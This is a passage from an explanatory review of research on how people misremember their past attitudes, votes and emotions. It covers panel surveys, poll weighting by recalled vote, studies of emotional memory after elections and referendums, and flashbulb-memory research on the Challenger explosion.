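It is less certain how deeply participants' attitudes changed. A participant may have remembered a week later that she had opposed the school proposal and given the same answer again, without feeling any differently about schools. A week is also a short interval. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) found that false feedback about faces changed people's preferences at first but had no effect a week later. Perhaps people's reasons for a view on schools last longer than their reasons for preferring a face.

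Students in the busing study changed their view and then misremembered the old one to match, whereas Strandberg's participants first acquired a false idea of their old view and then shifted their present view to match it. People seem to keep their past and present views in agreement by adjusting whichever is weaker at the time.

Keeping her old survey forms and consulting them is therefore good advice for Marta only if nobody has tampered with the forms. Going by the Lund figures, she has about an even chance of objecting to a false one, and if she starts to explain the answers on it, she may end up believing them. Researchers have since tried comparable tests on language models.

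### How far to trust these experiments

Because participants in these experiments are randomly assigned to the treatment, the results can show that a change of attitude causes people to misremember their old one, which is hard to show with records of ordinary people over ten years.

Some of the error could still come from a wish to seem consistent. Goethals and Reckman made this less likely by warning participants that they would check the answers, since a false claim would have looked worse than a change of mind. Wolfe and Williams found that asking for the recollection before the present belief made no difference to either answer. Conway and Ross's students reported more change than had happened, which a wish to seem consistent would not explain.

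A bigger reservation is that experimenters choose opinions they can change within an hour. Wolfe and Williams picked spanking partly because few of their students had children or knew the research, so the students would hold their beliefs about it loosely. They acknowledge that some students may have made up a belief when they first answered, which would have left them little to remember later. The results probably apply well to mild opinions like Marta's, but they are weaker evidence about a person's religion or lifelong political party.

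The replication record is uneven. Wolfe and Williams, and Strandberg and colleagues, each repeated their own main result with new participants. In *Depolarizing American Voters*, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) used choice blindness on Americans' ratings of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. They moved the ratings toward the middle of the scale, and many Democrats and Republicans accepted the milder ratings as their own.

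In 39 laboratories with nearly 5,000 participants, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested the essay method that Bem and McConnell relied on. People who wrote an essay against their own position ended up closer to the position they had argued for than people who wrote about something neutral. But it made no difference whether they felt free to refuse, which dissonance theorists had treated as essential. This result challenges the dissonance explanation of why attitudes change. The study measured present attitudes, not recollections, so it did not retest the finding that people forget their original attitudes.

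The time between the attitude change and the recollection is the hardest thing to correct for. In Wolfe and Williams's experiments, students recalled their first answers up to 11 weeks after giving them, but only about an hour after their attitudes changed. A student has a good chance of noticing such a recent change, because she can remember being surprised by the text. Someone who changes slowly has no such moment to remember, so errors outside the laboratory could be larger. They could also be smaller, because someone who changes over ten years may remember what she said in arguments with friends during that time.

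## Panel surveys of remembered opinions and votes

Panel surveys record changes of mind that people made on their own over years, whereas in the laboratory people change their minds within an hour on a topic the experimenter picked. Interviewers ask the same people the same questions at two or more dates, and at the later date they also ask what each person thought at the earlier one. This gives researchers each person's earlier answer (A1), later answer (A2) and recalled answer (R).

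Panel surveys have no strict control group because researchers do not assign people to change their minds. Instead, they use the people whose answers stayed the same as a comparison group. But because researchers classify people by their recorded answers, which contain measurement error, some of those counted as having changed their minds will have held the same view throughout.

### Party identification

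American political scientists routinely ask people whether they think of themselves as Democrats, Republicans or independents. Such surveys hardly existed before 1950, so for earlier decades researchers relied on older people's memories of their former party. Niemi, Katz and Newman (1979), in *Reconstructing Past Partisanship*, tested whether such memories are accurate, using a national panel interviewed in 1972, 1974 and 1976.

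In 1976 interviewers asked people which party they identified with, whether they had ever thought of themselves differently, and if so when. Niemi and colleagues used these answers to infer each person's party identification in 1972, and compared it with what the person had said that year. They leniently counted a recollection as correct if the person claimed to have switched during 1972, since the switch could have come before or after the 1972 interview.

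Over the four years, 25.8% of the 1,276 people moved between the three positions, but only 5.1% remembered a change, even on a generous count. Most people said they had not changed, including 96.1% of those whose answers had stayed the same and 91.1% of those whose answers had changed. Of the 36 people who had switched from one party to the other, 89% reported no change.

Three other panels provided a check on these figures. The first was a national sample from 1956 to 1960. The second was high school seniors interviewed in 1965 and again in 1973, and the third was one parent of each senior.

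| Panel | Recorded change | Remembered change | Unchanged people who said so | Changers who said they had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National, 1972–76 | 25.8% | 5.1% | 96.1% | 91.1% |
| National, 1956–60 | 22.9% | 3.1% | 97.7% | 93.2% |
| Parents, 1965–73 | 23.4% | 5.4% | 95.5% | 91.8% |
| High school seniors, 1965–73 | 42.2% | 25.2% | 83.7% | 67.4% |

The seniors noticed more of their changes than their parents did, but about one in six of those who had not changed reported a change anyway. Overall, the seniors misremembered their old party more often than their parents did. This fits Ross's account rather well. People who have just lived through the years from 18 to 26 probably expect their politics to have changed, so they remember a change whether or not there was one.

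Interest in politics improved recall only a little. People who followed public affairs most of the time got their 1972 position wrong in at least 14% of cases, compared with at least 18.9% for the whole sample. A quarter of the 1972–76 panel also gave contradictory answers in different interviews about whether they had ever changed party.

### How many of the changers had really changed

Zaller and Feldman (1992) point out that two interviews cannot distinguish a lasting change of mind from random variation in answers. Panels with three and five waves, they add, strongly suggest that almost all the instability in survey answers is random. *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020) reports a milder version of this result from a large American survey. Most of the observed change was short-lived or measurement error, though lasting change was somewhat more common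 among the young and on high-profile issues. If so, many people who told the interviewers in 1976 that they had not changed were right.

In Niemi and colleagues' full table, 191 of the 329 people whose answers changed (58%) had only moved between supporting a party and being an independent who leaned toward the same party. A person could easily make that move twice in a month without changing their view of the party. Interviewers also did not ask people who were now leaning toward a party whether they had once supported it outright, so 97 of the 329 had no way to report their change.

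Excluding everyone who leaned toward a party in 1976 removes that flaw. Among the rest, 22.4% had changed and 3.6% remembered a change. Even if everyone who remembered a change had really changed, only about 16% of the changers remembered it. At least 84% therefore did not, compared with the well-known figure of 91%.

Noise is the larger worry, and a small calculation shows how far it can go. Suppose that a fraction f of the recorded changers had not really changed, and that they reported a change as rarely as other unchanged people did, 3.9% of the time. Let d be the percentage of real changers who reported their change. Since 8.9% of all recorded changers reported one,

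8.9 = 3.9f + (1 − f)d

If half of the recorded changers were noise, about 14% of the real changers noticed that they had changed. That share rises to about 24% if three-quarters were noise, and to 54% if nine-tenths were. Noise would have to account for about 95% of the recorded changers for everyone who really changed to have noticed. So the finding holds even with a lot of noise, but not under the most extreme reading of "almost all".

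People who switched parties ought to settle the question, since nobody wavers between Democrat and Republican quite as they do between 3 and 4 on a scale, but there were only 36 of them. Clerical errors have little effect on the total. *Reconstructing Past Partisanship in Britain*, a companion article on a British panel (1980), cites over 98% agreement across three interviews on people's race and sex. But if clerks had recorded the wrong party for even 1% of the Americans, about 13 of the 36 switches would be false.

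Other studies have found similar results. *Can Voters Predict Changes in Their Own Attitudes?* (Lowenthal and Loewenstein, 2001) cites the Canadian researcher MacDermid, who found that a third of the people in Canadian election panels reported a consistent party attachment even when theirs had changed.

### Opinions on public issues

People may repeat a party label out of habit. In *Stability and change in political attitudes*, the political scientist Gregory Markus (1986) looked at opinions instead, using later interviews with the same high school seniors and their parents. He compared their 1973 and 1982 answers on subjects such as welfare spending, equality for women and where they stood between liberal and conservative. In 1982 they also tried to recall their 1973 positions.

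Their positions had been fairly stable, but they overestimated that stability. Their recollections of their 1973 positions followed their 1982 answers more closely than their actual 1973 answers. Psychologists cite this result more than almost any other on the subject, but it is weaker evidence than it seems.

If nobody's attitude had changed between 1973 and 1982, everybody remembered perfectly, and the answers had a reliability of 0.7, the 1973 answer and the recollection would share only the true attitude and would correlate at 0.7. The 1982 answer and the recollection would also share some of their error, as Marta's A2 and R did. If those errors correlated at 0.5, the two would correlate at 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Recall would follow the present answer more closely than the old one without any distortion of memory. Consistency bias would produce the pattern in Markus's comparison, but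 ordinary measurement error would also produce a fair amount of it.

The difference between the generations is harder to attribute to noise. Lowenthal and Loewenstein report that parents believed their political views had changed more than their children believed theirs had, though the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they had changed. They explain this by the common but apparently mistaken theory that people grow more conservative with age. A father of 55 who believes it will infer that he was more progressive at 46. In the formula for reconstruction, his T is larger than his daughter's but can still be smaller than the real change, so the parents could overestimate their stability and yet remember more change than their children did.

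The difference between generations had been reversed for party identification, with the young remembering far more change. The belief about ageing may apply to a person's outlook but not to their party. The young were also at a different stage of life in the earlier interviews.

#### Whole generations misremembering

For *Recalling Attitudes* (1982), Tom Smith of the National Opinion Research Center in Chicago added questions to that year's General Social Survey, which interviews a national sample of Americans. After people gave their current views on Communism, busing and laws against marriage between black and white people, the interviewer asked what they had thought in 1972. Smith had no panel, so he compared these recollections with the answers that other people had given to the survey in 1972 or 1973. He first reweighted the 1982 sample so that each birth cohort had the same weight as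 ten years earlier.

A comparison of this kind cannot identify which people misremembered. But random errors in individual answers largely cancel out in the percentages, or affect both surveys alike, so they do little to weaken Smith's findings.

Respondents' recollections closely matched the 1972 figures on busing but not on intermarriage. In 1972, 39.3% of white respondents favoured laws against intermarriage. In 1982, 40.5% of the same cohorts favoured such laws, but 47% of the cohorts said they had favoured them in 1972. They remembered becoming more tolerant when, as a group, they had not. The country had become more tolerant because younger people had replaced older ones, and it seems likely that many respondents mistook the national change for a change in their own views.

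The error was larger for Communism, with people overstating the share of them who had considered it the worst form of government by 26.5 percentage points. Americans had become less hostile for a while in the early 1970s, when relations with the Soviet Union warmed. Smith suspects that his respondents were thinking of the McCarthy era, some twenty years earlier.

Most individuals, meanwhile, gave the same answer for 1972 as for 1982:

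| | Present and recalled answers agree (1982) | Answers four to six weeks apart agree (early 1970s) |
|---|---|---|
| Busing | 91.9% | 85.5% |
| Intermarriage | 93.3% | 86.3% |
| Communism (two categories) | 87.1% | 80.6% |

People's views must shift more in ten years than in six weeks, so recollections that match the present this well cannot all be genuine. Smith concludes that people were projecting their current views backward, and acknowledges that asking about past views right after present ones may have encouraged this. The errors in the group totals, however, came not from projection but from the minority who remembered a change and got its size or direction wrong. The totals would have been closer to the truth if everyone had repeated their present answer.

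The Dutch researchers Jaspers, Lubbers and De Graaf (2009) tested individuals over a similar period. In *Measuring Once Twice*, they compared people's 1995 attitudes to euthanasia, homosexuality and the presence of migrants with what the same people in 2006 remembered having thought. The dates and topics match those of *Sociaal Culturele Ontwikkelingen in Nederland, SOCON panel 1995-2006*, whose organizers returned to their 1995 respondents mainly to find out how well people recall old attitudes.

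Jaspers and colleagues found a strong consistency bias, and the recollections also implied the wrong overall trend. People who said they were more certain remembered better, but almost no other group did. The finding of consistency bias relies on single answers from 1995, so it is open to the same objection as Markus's result. That objection does not apply to the trend error, for the reason given for Smith's.

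They also used the recalled attitudes in place of the recorded ones in statistical models of cause and effect, and found few significant differences. This is not so surprising if nearly everybody misremembers their past attitudes in the same way, because the people who were more hostile to migrants in 1995 will mostly still appear more hostile, and the models depend mainly on those relative differences.

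Elections give people a reason to change their attitudes quickly, and some who argue against a candidate in a primary back that candidate in the general election. The psychologist Rebecca Hofstein Grady surveyed 602 Americans, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid jobs, at three points during the 2016 presidential campaign. Across the parties, people's memories of their past attitudes strongly followed their present ones, over an interval of months rather than a decade.

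### Remembering a vote

Waldahl and Aardal (2000), who had studied Norwegian voters since the 1960s, write that research from many countries shows that many people report their past votes incorrectly. Yet a vote should be easier to remember than an attitude, since it is a single act on a known day, with a short list of options, and the voter may have talked about it that evening. In *Memory for Past Vote*, Himmelweit, Biberian and Stockdale (1978) had already objected to treating recalled votes as the votes actually cast. They also asked how much worse memory is for the election before last than for the most recent one.

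The secret ballot makes remembered votes harder to check. Official records in Sweden and the United States show whether someone voted but not for whom. Researchers therefore compare two statements by the same person, or compare a whole sample's recalled votes with the official result (Durand, Deslauriers and Valois, 2015, *Should Recall of Previous Votes Be Used to Adjust Estimates of Voting Intention?*). In a vote panel, A1 is itself a report, usually given within a few weeks of the election.

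Wrong answers about a past vote come from at least three sources, and each produces a different pattern of errors. Voters who have forgotten will say so or guess, and their guesses will be spread across the parties. Voters whose memory follows their present preference will name the party they now support, so the error appears only in people who have switched. Some voters claim to have backed the winner, whichever party they now support.

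In three German panels between 1998 and 2008, interviewers asked people how they had voted, then asked again about the same vote two to four years later. Between 61% and 66% named the same party both times. Germans cast two votes, one for a local candidate and one for a party, and may split them between parties. Among people who had given both votes to one party, 70% to 79% remembered correctly, compared with 36% to 38% of those who had split their votes. In the last panel, most of those who had split their votes remembered voting for a single party. Age and education made almost no difference to recall.

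In the first of these panels, switching parties reduced the accuracy of recall more than splitting a vote did. Switching lowered the chance of correctly recalling a past vote by more than 40 percentage points for people who had voted for one party and by more than 50 for those who had split their vote. Dutch and Norwegian researchers had found the same link between switching and misremembering. Surveys that measure switching by asking people how they voted last time will therefore underestimate it.

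Noise is a smaller problem for remembered votes than for remembered attitudes, because a vote is a definite act and few people are unsure what they did three weeks ago. The German researchers found no sign that first reports became less accurate with time since election day. Dropout is a bigger problem. The three panels lost between 48% and 75% of their members, and those who stayed were generally more interested in politics, which went with better recall. The public probably remembers its votes less well than these figures suggest.

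A voter who names the wrong party in one interview may name the right one in the next, so *If I Recall Correctly* (2016) analyses forgetting and recollecting as separate events.

Comparing a whole sample's recalled votes with the official result can show whether too many people claim to have backed the winner. In a second 1982 report, this one on votes, Smith (1982) notes that earlier studies consistently found too many people claiming to have voted and to have chosen the winner, and that the surplus for the winner grew as the election receded. This surplus is hard to separate from the effect of present preference, because winners are often popular for a time. The clearest test is a winner who has since become unpopular. If people remember whatever suits their present view, that winner's recalled share should fall below the real one, but if they like to have been on the winning side, it should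 stay above.

Part of the surplus may have nothing to do with memory. *The Pro-Incumbent Bias in the 1978 and 1980 National Election Studies* (1983) describes two American surveys that overstated the vote for sitting members of the House of Representatives, by about 14 points in 1978 and 7 in 1980. The choice of districts accounted for less than 3 points. The main cause was that questions asked before the one about the vote had drawn people's attention to a candidate's name.

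### Weighting polls by recalled vote

Misremembered votes can affect election polls. When a sample contains too few supporters of a party, pollsters can ask respondents how they voted in the last election and give more weight to under-represented groups until the recalled votes match the official result. This corrects for some voters' tendency to avoid polls, but it also carries any errors of memory into the forecast. *How Weighting by Past Vote Can Improve Estimates of Voting Intentions* supports the practice but warns that weighting by an unreliable measure of past vote can have substantial effects.

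Weighting a poll by recalled vote can hide a real swing when people misremember how they voted. Suppose that 1,000 respondents mirror the electorate exactly, and that 520 of them voted Blue last time and 480 voted Red. Since then, 60 Blue voters have switched to Red, so Red now has 54%. If half of those 60 recall having voted Red all along, the recalled vote is 490 Blue to 510 Red. The pollster concludes that the sample has too few Blue voters, weights respondents who recall voting Blue by 520/490 and those who recall voting Red by 480/510, and publishes 51.2% for Red, which misses nearly half of the real swing. If all 60 had misremembered, the weighted poll would show 52% for Blue and 48% for Red, the same as the last election.

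When people falsely report having voted for the winner, weighting by recalled vote biases the estimate in another direction, understating the winner's current support. If nobody has switched, but 20 loyal Red voters claim to have voted for Blue, which won, weighting cuts Blue's true 52% to about 50%.

Before the 2024 presidential election, American pollsters disagreed about whether to weight polls by respondents' recalled 2020 vote. Polls had understated support for Donald Trump in 2016 and 2020, and many firms adopted the method to avoid a third miss. Others, including the *New York Times* and Siena College, refused, arguing that recall is unreliable and that the method pulls a poll toward the previous result. The final polls understated Trump again, though by less than in 2020. That does not show who was right, because weighting by inaccurate memories can still improve a forecast if the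 unweighted sample is even less accurate.

### COVID-19 and the direction of the error

Studies of elections and party labels mostly find that recollections shift toward people's present views, but they don't show why. *Historical narratives about the COVID-19 pandemic are motivationally biased* (Sprengholz et al., 2023) comes closer to identifying a motive, because it covers two groups with opposing loyalties looking back at the same events. It reports four studies of 10,776 people in 11 countries. Where participants had rated the risk earlier in the pandemic, Sprengholz and colleagues could compare those ratings with what the same people later remembered thinking.

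Vaccinated people tended to remember having seen more risk than they had reported at the time, and unvaccinated people less. The distortions were larger among those who identified strongly with their vaccination status. Noise is unlikely to explain this pattern. If vaccinated people were more worried to begin with, as seems likely, guessing and forgetting should have pulled both groups' recollections toward the middle, but the recollections moved apart.

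Telling participants about common errors of recall did not reduce the bias, and neither did small payments for accuracy. Large payments partly reduced it. So some people could apparently have improved on their first answer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone is already giving their best guess. But much of the error remained even with large payments, and the participants who still made errors presumably believed their answers.

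## Memories of past emotions

The people in the COVID-19 studies were recalling a judgment about danger. Recalling how frightened they had been is different, because fear and anger usually pass much sooner than opinions do. Marta can reconstruct her old opinion of the road charge by assuming that she has always held her current one, but this doesn't work for a fear that has passed.

Appraisal theorists think people start instead from an appraisal, a judgment of what an event means for their goals. *Remembering past emotions* attributes positive emotions to events that further a person's goals and negative emotions to events that hinder them. More specific emotions go with more specific appraisals, such as anger with an obstacle and fear with not knowing how things will turn out.

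Suppose Marta was angry when her first bill for the charge arrived, because she saw it as a tax on going to work. At 40 she sees it as the price of a quieter street. She may still remember some of the anger, but where the memory has faded she will have to work out how the bill would have made her feel. Because she now judges the charge less harshly, she will probably remember mild irritation.

### Ross Perot's supporters

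*Reconstructing memory for emotions* (Levine, 1997) tested this on supporters of Ross Perot, a Texas businessman who ran for president as an independent in 1992. Perot abruptly left the race in July and re-entered before the November election. In July, 227 supporters rated their emotional reactions to his withdrawal and described how they interpreted it. After the election, 147 of them recalled those reactions and gave their current view of Perot.

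Some had gone back to him by then and others had turned against him. Levine, Murphy and colleagues (2021), in *Remembering Facts versus Feelings in the Wake of Political Events*, summarize how their memories differed:

| View of Perot in November | Hope, as recalled | Anger, as recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Stronger than reported in July | Weaker than reported in July |
| Had turned against him | Weaker than reported in July | As strong as reported in July |

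Those who had turned against Perot remembered their anger accurately, probably because the anger they had felt in July fit their opinion of him in November. They probably didn't have better memories than the others, since they misremembered how hopeful they had been. A man who had gone back to supporting Perot and remembered being only a little annoyed might conclude that he had never really fallen out with him.

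Some researchers had argued that intense emotions stay in memory permanently, which these results contradict. Levine also found no general tendency to exaggerate.

Careless answers in July can't explain the pattern, because there is no reason carelessness would have skewed answers one way among people who later returned to Perot and the other way among people who did not. A bad mood in November is harder to rule out, since it could have made someone both judge Perot harshly and remember more anger. Also, a third of the original group did not answer the second time.

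### A verdict and an exam

In October 1995 a jury acquitted the former American football star O. J. Simpson of murdering his former wife and her friend. A week later, Levine and four colleagues (2001) asked people how they had reacted to the verdict. They asked them to recall those reactions two months later and again after more than a year. People whose opinion of Simpson's guilt had changed more after two months had less stable memories of how happy or angry they had been.

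*Sources of Bias in Memory for Emotional Reactions to Brexit* (Schmidt, Muzzulini and colleagues, 2021) reports that people who thought Simpson was guilty two months after the verdict overestimated their earlier anger and underestimated their earlier happiness. People who at that point saw the verdict as unexpected overestimated how surprised they had been. A bad mood might make people remember more anger and less happiness, but it is not obvious why it would make them remember more surprise.

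Safer, Levine and Drapalski (2002) studied how students remembered their anxiety before a university exam. According to *Predicted and Remembered Emotion* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2020), students rated their anxiety immediately before the exam and recalled it a week later, when only some had learned their grade. Compared with those still waiting, students who had learned they did well underestimated how anxious they had been, and students who had learned they did badly overestimated it.

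This is the most convincing of the three studies. The grade came after the anxiety, so it can't have affected how anxious the students were. An examiner gave the grade, so a student's careless tick or bad mood could not have produced both the grade and the error in memory. Presumably a student with a poor grade decided that the exam had been a serious threat and inferred that she must have been terrified.

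A more direct test would change people's appraisals experimentally and see whether their memories change too. *Reappraising a Parent can Occur With Non-suggestive Questions* reports an experiment that tried to give some participants a higher opinion of their mothers and others a lower one. Afterwards, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much happiness, interest, sadness or anger they remembered feeling toward their mothers in childhood, although the difference in happiness was close to significant.

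The null result is some evidence against the claim that appraisals cause the errors, but an effect would have been hard to produce here. People judge their mothers thousands of times, and a short set of questions may not change that judgment enough to affect memories of a whole childhood. The causal claim therefore depends heavily on the exam study.

### Feelings about an event and general mood

Kaplan and colleagues (2016) found that whether people overestimate or underestimate the intensity of a past feeling depends on which feeling they recall. *Forgetting Feelings* reports two studies, one after the 2008 American presidential election and one after the 2012 election. A few days after each election, participants reported how they felt about the result and how they felt in general. A month later, they recalled both. They remembered their feelings about the result as weaker than they had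 reported, and their general mood as more intense. They also remembered their mood less accurately than their feelings about the result.

A hypothetical voter shows how the same process can produce both errors. He rated his disappointment at the 2012 result as 8 out of 10, but the rest of his week was ordinary, so he rated his general unhappiness as only 4. A month later the election matters less to him, and he remembers the disappointment as a 7. When he tries to remember his mood that week, he thinks only of the election, forgets a pleasant lunch with his sister, and answers 6.

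Kaplan and colleagues found evidence that participants underestimated their earlier feelings about the election partly because it had become less important to them over the month. They also found evidence that participants overestimated their earlier mood partly because they had reacted strongly to the election.

The distinction may explain why research on everyday feelings so often finds exaggeration. According to *Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions*, people tend to overestimate both their positive and negative past emotions, and usually the negative ones more. Schmidt and colleagues cite studies in which psychiatric patients overestimated their past depression and people with chronic pain overestimated their past anxiety. These states lasted for days or weeks. But former smokers also overestimated how badly they had felt about their first relapse, which was a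 single event, so the distinction does not explain every case.

The error matters in medicine because a patient who remembers her mood before a treatment as worse than it was will give the treatment too much credit, much as Conway and Ross's students did with their study skills course.

### How accurate emotional memory is

People still have some idea of how they felt. The largest of these studies followed 957 Americans through the 2016 presidential election. Levine and colleagues asked them about two days after Donald Trump's victory how happy, angry and scared they were about it, and three weeks after the election asked them to recall those answers. They subtracted the average of anger and fear from happiness to give each person a score between −8 and 8. The reported and remembered scores correlated at 0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

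Some of that correlation requires very little memory. About 30% of participants thought Trump's victory was good for the country and 70% thought it was bad, and the two groups' average scores were more than 7 points apart. The standard deviation of all the scores was 5.25. If everybody had remembered only which group they were in and given its average score, the correlation would still have been at least 0.63. The actual correlation was 0.93, so people also remembered how strongly they had felt.

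The average person's remembered score was 1.31 points away from the reported one. An error with a standard deviation of about 1.16 points would account for all of that difference, by the same calculation that gave an average absolute difference of 1.13s for people whose attitudes had not changed. For the error to be that small, the ratings would need a reliability of about 0.95, and few questionnaires do better. So most participants may have remembered their feelings about as well as this kind of rating can measure.

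The errors were hardly larger after six months. The 2021 study by Levine and colleagues includes 571 people from the same project, who recalled their feelings in the spring of 2017. They were off by about 1.5 points on average on the same scale, but some were much further off, and the least accurate participant was off by more than 11 points.

Thirty-three of the 571 participants had highly superior autobiographical memory, a rare ability to remember details of one's life from decades ago. They answered 62% of multiple-choice questions about the campaign correctly, compared with 51% for everyone else. But they remembered their feelings no more accurately, so a better memory for events doesn't seem to be enough to remember feelings better. However, everyone remembered their feelings so well that there was little room for the 33 to do better, and with so few of them, the study could easily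 have missed a small advantage.

People were also poor judges of their own accuracy. Three weeks after the election, participants' ratings of how accurately they had remembered their feelings correlated at only 0.17 with their actual accuracy. They trusted vivid memories, although vividness was almost unrelated to accuracy.

### Are individuals biased, or only inconsistent?

Memories can be accurate on average even when individuals make errors in opposite directions, and many of these researchers consider this the more important finding. Schmidt and colleagues asked 96 British people who had wanted to remain in the European Union how they felt when they learned the result of the 2016 referendum, first within two weeks and again 18 months later. On a scale from 0 to 10, their negative emotions averaged 6.03 in the first reports and 5.89 in the later memories, which is not a significant difference.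 But 46.9% remembered weaker negative emotions than they had reported, and 42.7% remembered stronger ones.

The split alone is not evidence of bias, because random variation would also push about half the answers up and half down. Evidence of bias has to come from something that predicts the direction of people's errors. In both the British and the American studies, the best predictor was how people felt at the time of recall. The worse they now felt about the referendum or Trump's victory, the worse they remembered having felt.

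The size of this link is hard to estimate because the American analysis subtracts the same first answer from both the remembered feeling and the present one. Careless first answers would therefore create a link even if nobody's memory were biased. Wolfe and Williams's mediation analysis has the same problem.

To avoid this, Schmidt and colleagues adjust statistically for the first answer. But that answer is a noisy measure of how people felt, so the adjustment is incomplete, and present feelings may appear to predict memories only because they are correlated with the old feelings. Markus's comparison of political attitudes had the same weakness. The exam study has neither problem, which is a good reason to believe that the bias is real, but it doesn't show how large the bias is after an election.

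Schmidt and colleagues also tried to find out whether people remember past emotions by consulting their present judgment of the event or their present feelings about it. People who now thought the referendum more important remembered more negative emotion, but this link disappeared when the analysis controlled for their present feelings. Many were still upset 18 months later, so they could consult the feeling directly. The students in the exam study were no longer nervous once they had their grades, so they probably had to rely on their judgment of the exam.

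### Anger, fear and a bad year

In the 2016 study, participants on average remembered being angrier than they had reported, by 0.28 points on a nine-point scale, and less scared, by 0.30. They also remembered being slightly less happy. The same researchers asked 733 people in Ireland about the 2018 referendum that ended the country's constitutional restrictions on abortion. Six months later, both sides remembered being angrier than they had reported. The 68 participants on the losing side also remembered being less scared, by almost a point.

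Levine and colleagues suggest that fear depends on uncertainty, which is hard to recall once people know what happened. Anger depends on who or what got in the way, which people tend to remember about a political defeat. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure how certain people felt or whom they blamed, and they point out that other studies don't always find more exaggeration for anger.

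*Overestimating the intensity of negative feelings in autobiographical memory* (Castillo, Fan and colleagues, 2024) found a small memory error that present feelings alone can't explain. In 2020, during the pandemic, people rated how much stress 17 problems were causing them, such as seeing friends less or having trouble getting groceries. About 13 months later, 726 of them rated their stress again and tried to recall their first ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average stress had fallen from 2.30 to 2.11, but they remembered their earlier stress as 2.40.

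If memories only shifted toward present feelings, the remembered average would have been below 2.30. People with more stress in 2021 did remember more stress in 2020, so present feelings still affected individual memories. But most people probably also believed that 2020 had been a terrible year and that things had since improved. In the reconstruction formula, such a belief moves recollections away from the present. The same team found that Americans overestimated their negative feelings about the September 2001 attacks.

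### Whether the errors serve a purpose

Several psychologists think misremembering feelings is useful. *Functions of remembering and misremembering emotion* (2009) starts from the fact that people use remembered emotions to decide what to do next. *Sources of Bias in Memory for Emotions* describes these memories as summaries of how past experiences bear on present goals, and says people update the summaries as their experience and goals change. On this view, a man who was terrified of a neighbour's dog and then found it friendly is better off remembering only mild alarm. That memory is less accurate, but it better prepares him for the next time he meets the dog.

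*Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions* describes another proposal, that exaggerating negative feelings helped our ancestors survive by making them avoid danger. The elections and the Irish referendum count against this, at least as a general rule, because the emotion people underestimated was fear, which is the one most closely tied to danger.

Memory errors might also help people cope. Safer, Bonanno and Field (2001) asked people about their grief six months after the death of a husband or wife, and years later asked them to recall it. Castillo and colleagues report that the remembered grief was on average only 2.1% weaker than the original rating. But people whose well-being had improved little were more likely to overestimate their earlier grief, which may have let them feel they had made progress.

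Reconstruction predicts the same result without assuming that people seek comfort, since people who still feel bad will infer that they felt bad then. The pandemic data support the coping explanation slightly more, because people whose well-being had improved less overestimated their past stress more, even after Castillo and colleagues accounted for present stress. But the measure of well-being also covered depression and anxiety, and a depressed person may remember everything as worse. Exaggerated memories of a bad year could also be what makes people feel worse.

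It is easy to invent a purpose for almost any of these errors. A student who did badly might overestimate her past anxiety to motivate herself to study, or underestimate it to protect her confidence. Researchers could separate purpose from reconstruction by giving students the same poor grade and telling only half of them that they must retake the exam. The two groups should remember different amounts of anxiety if memory serves present goals, but about the same amount if people only reconstruct what they must have felt. None of these studies made that comparison, and reconstruction alone can explain their results.

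## Confidence in vivid memories that are wrong

Most people trust a clear memory more than a vague one. If Marta says she was probably against the road charge ten years ago but can't be sure, the interviewer will treat her answer as a guess. If she says she distinctly remembers being mildly in favour, he will probably take it as fact. He is right to do so only if confident memories are more accurate.

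Psychologists have studied confidence in wrong memories most closely with memories of shocking news. Talarico (2024), in *Flashbulb Memory*, defines flashbulb memories as durable, vivid and confident memories of how people learned of an important and surprising public event that they did not experience themselves. Remembering that a neighbour told you about the September 11, 2001 attacks on the stairs is a flashbulb memory, but knowing that hijackers seized four planes that day is not. These memories suit research because people are very sure of them, and researchers can collect written accounts soon after the news breaks and ask again years later.

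### The photograph theory

Roger Brown and James Kulik introduced the term "flashbulb memory" in 1977, after asking people how they had learned of President Kennedy's assassination more than a decade earlier and of other shocking events. Harsch (2010) recounts in *Flashbulb Memories as Narrative Tales* that people remembered where they had been and who had told them, along with details of no apparent use. One man remembered holding a carton of Viceroy cigarettes.

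Brown and Kulik proposed that the brain has a special mechanism for such moments. It registers that an event is new and surprising, then assesses whether the event has consequences for the person. If it does, the brain stores whatever the person is attending to, all within seconds. In their account, talking about the event later makes the memory easier to recall but does not alter it. Their proposal applies the "xerox model" of memory to a few extraordinary moments.

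Brown and Kulik's claim about flashbulb memories was narrower than its critics often suggest. Curci and Conway point out that Brown and Kulik called such a memory "very far from complete" and reported gaps in their own memories of the Kennedy assassination. But they thought that what the memory did contain was an accurate record, and they had no evidence for this. They counted people as having a flashbulb memory if they claimed to remember the moment and gave at least one detail, and they had no accounts from 1963 to check the details against. Day and Ross (2014), in *Predicting confidence in flashbulb memories*, suggest that the two men's confidence in their own memories probably contributed to their belief that such memories are accurate.

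### The Challenger explosion

Ulric Neisser, a psychologist at Emory University, argued that researchers should record people's first accounts of an event as soon as possible after it happens. About 23 hours after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, he and Nicole Harsch had 106 Emory students write down how they had heard the news. Forty-four of them answered the same questions again in the autumn of 1988 and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

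Neisser and Harsch's *Phantom flashbulbs* (1992) opens with a student they call RT. The day after the Challenger explosion, she wrote that some people had come into her religion class talking about it, and that she turned on the television only after class. In 1988 she wrote that she had been watching television with her roommate when a news flash came on. She gave this later account the highest confidence rating for the source of the news, the place, what she was doing, who was with her and how she felt.

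Neisser and Harsch scored each later account against the first one. They gave up to two points each for the place, the activity and the source of the news, and a seventh point based on the time of day and the other people present. Nearly right answers earned partial credit. The average score was 2.95 out of 7, but the students' average confidence was 4.17 out of 5. Three students scored 7, and 15 scored 0 or 1.

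Harsch interviewed 40 of the students again in the spring of 1989. Their confidence in their memories correlated at 0.29 with their accuracy, which is not statistically significant. With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.55, so confidence may have been somewhat related to accuracy. The study does show that people can be very confident in very inaccurate memories.

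Confidence was more closely related to how well a student's 1988 and 1989 accounts agreed (a correlation of 0.57) and to how vividly the student pictured the scene (0.52). Vividness was unrelated to accuracy. The students seem to have been confident when their story had stopped changing, whether or not it was accurate.

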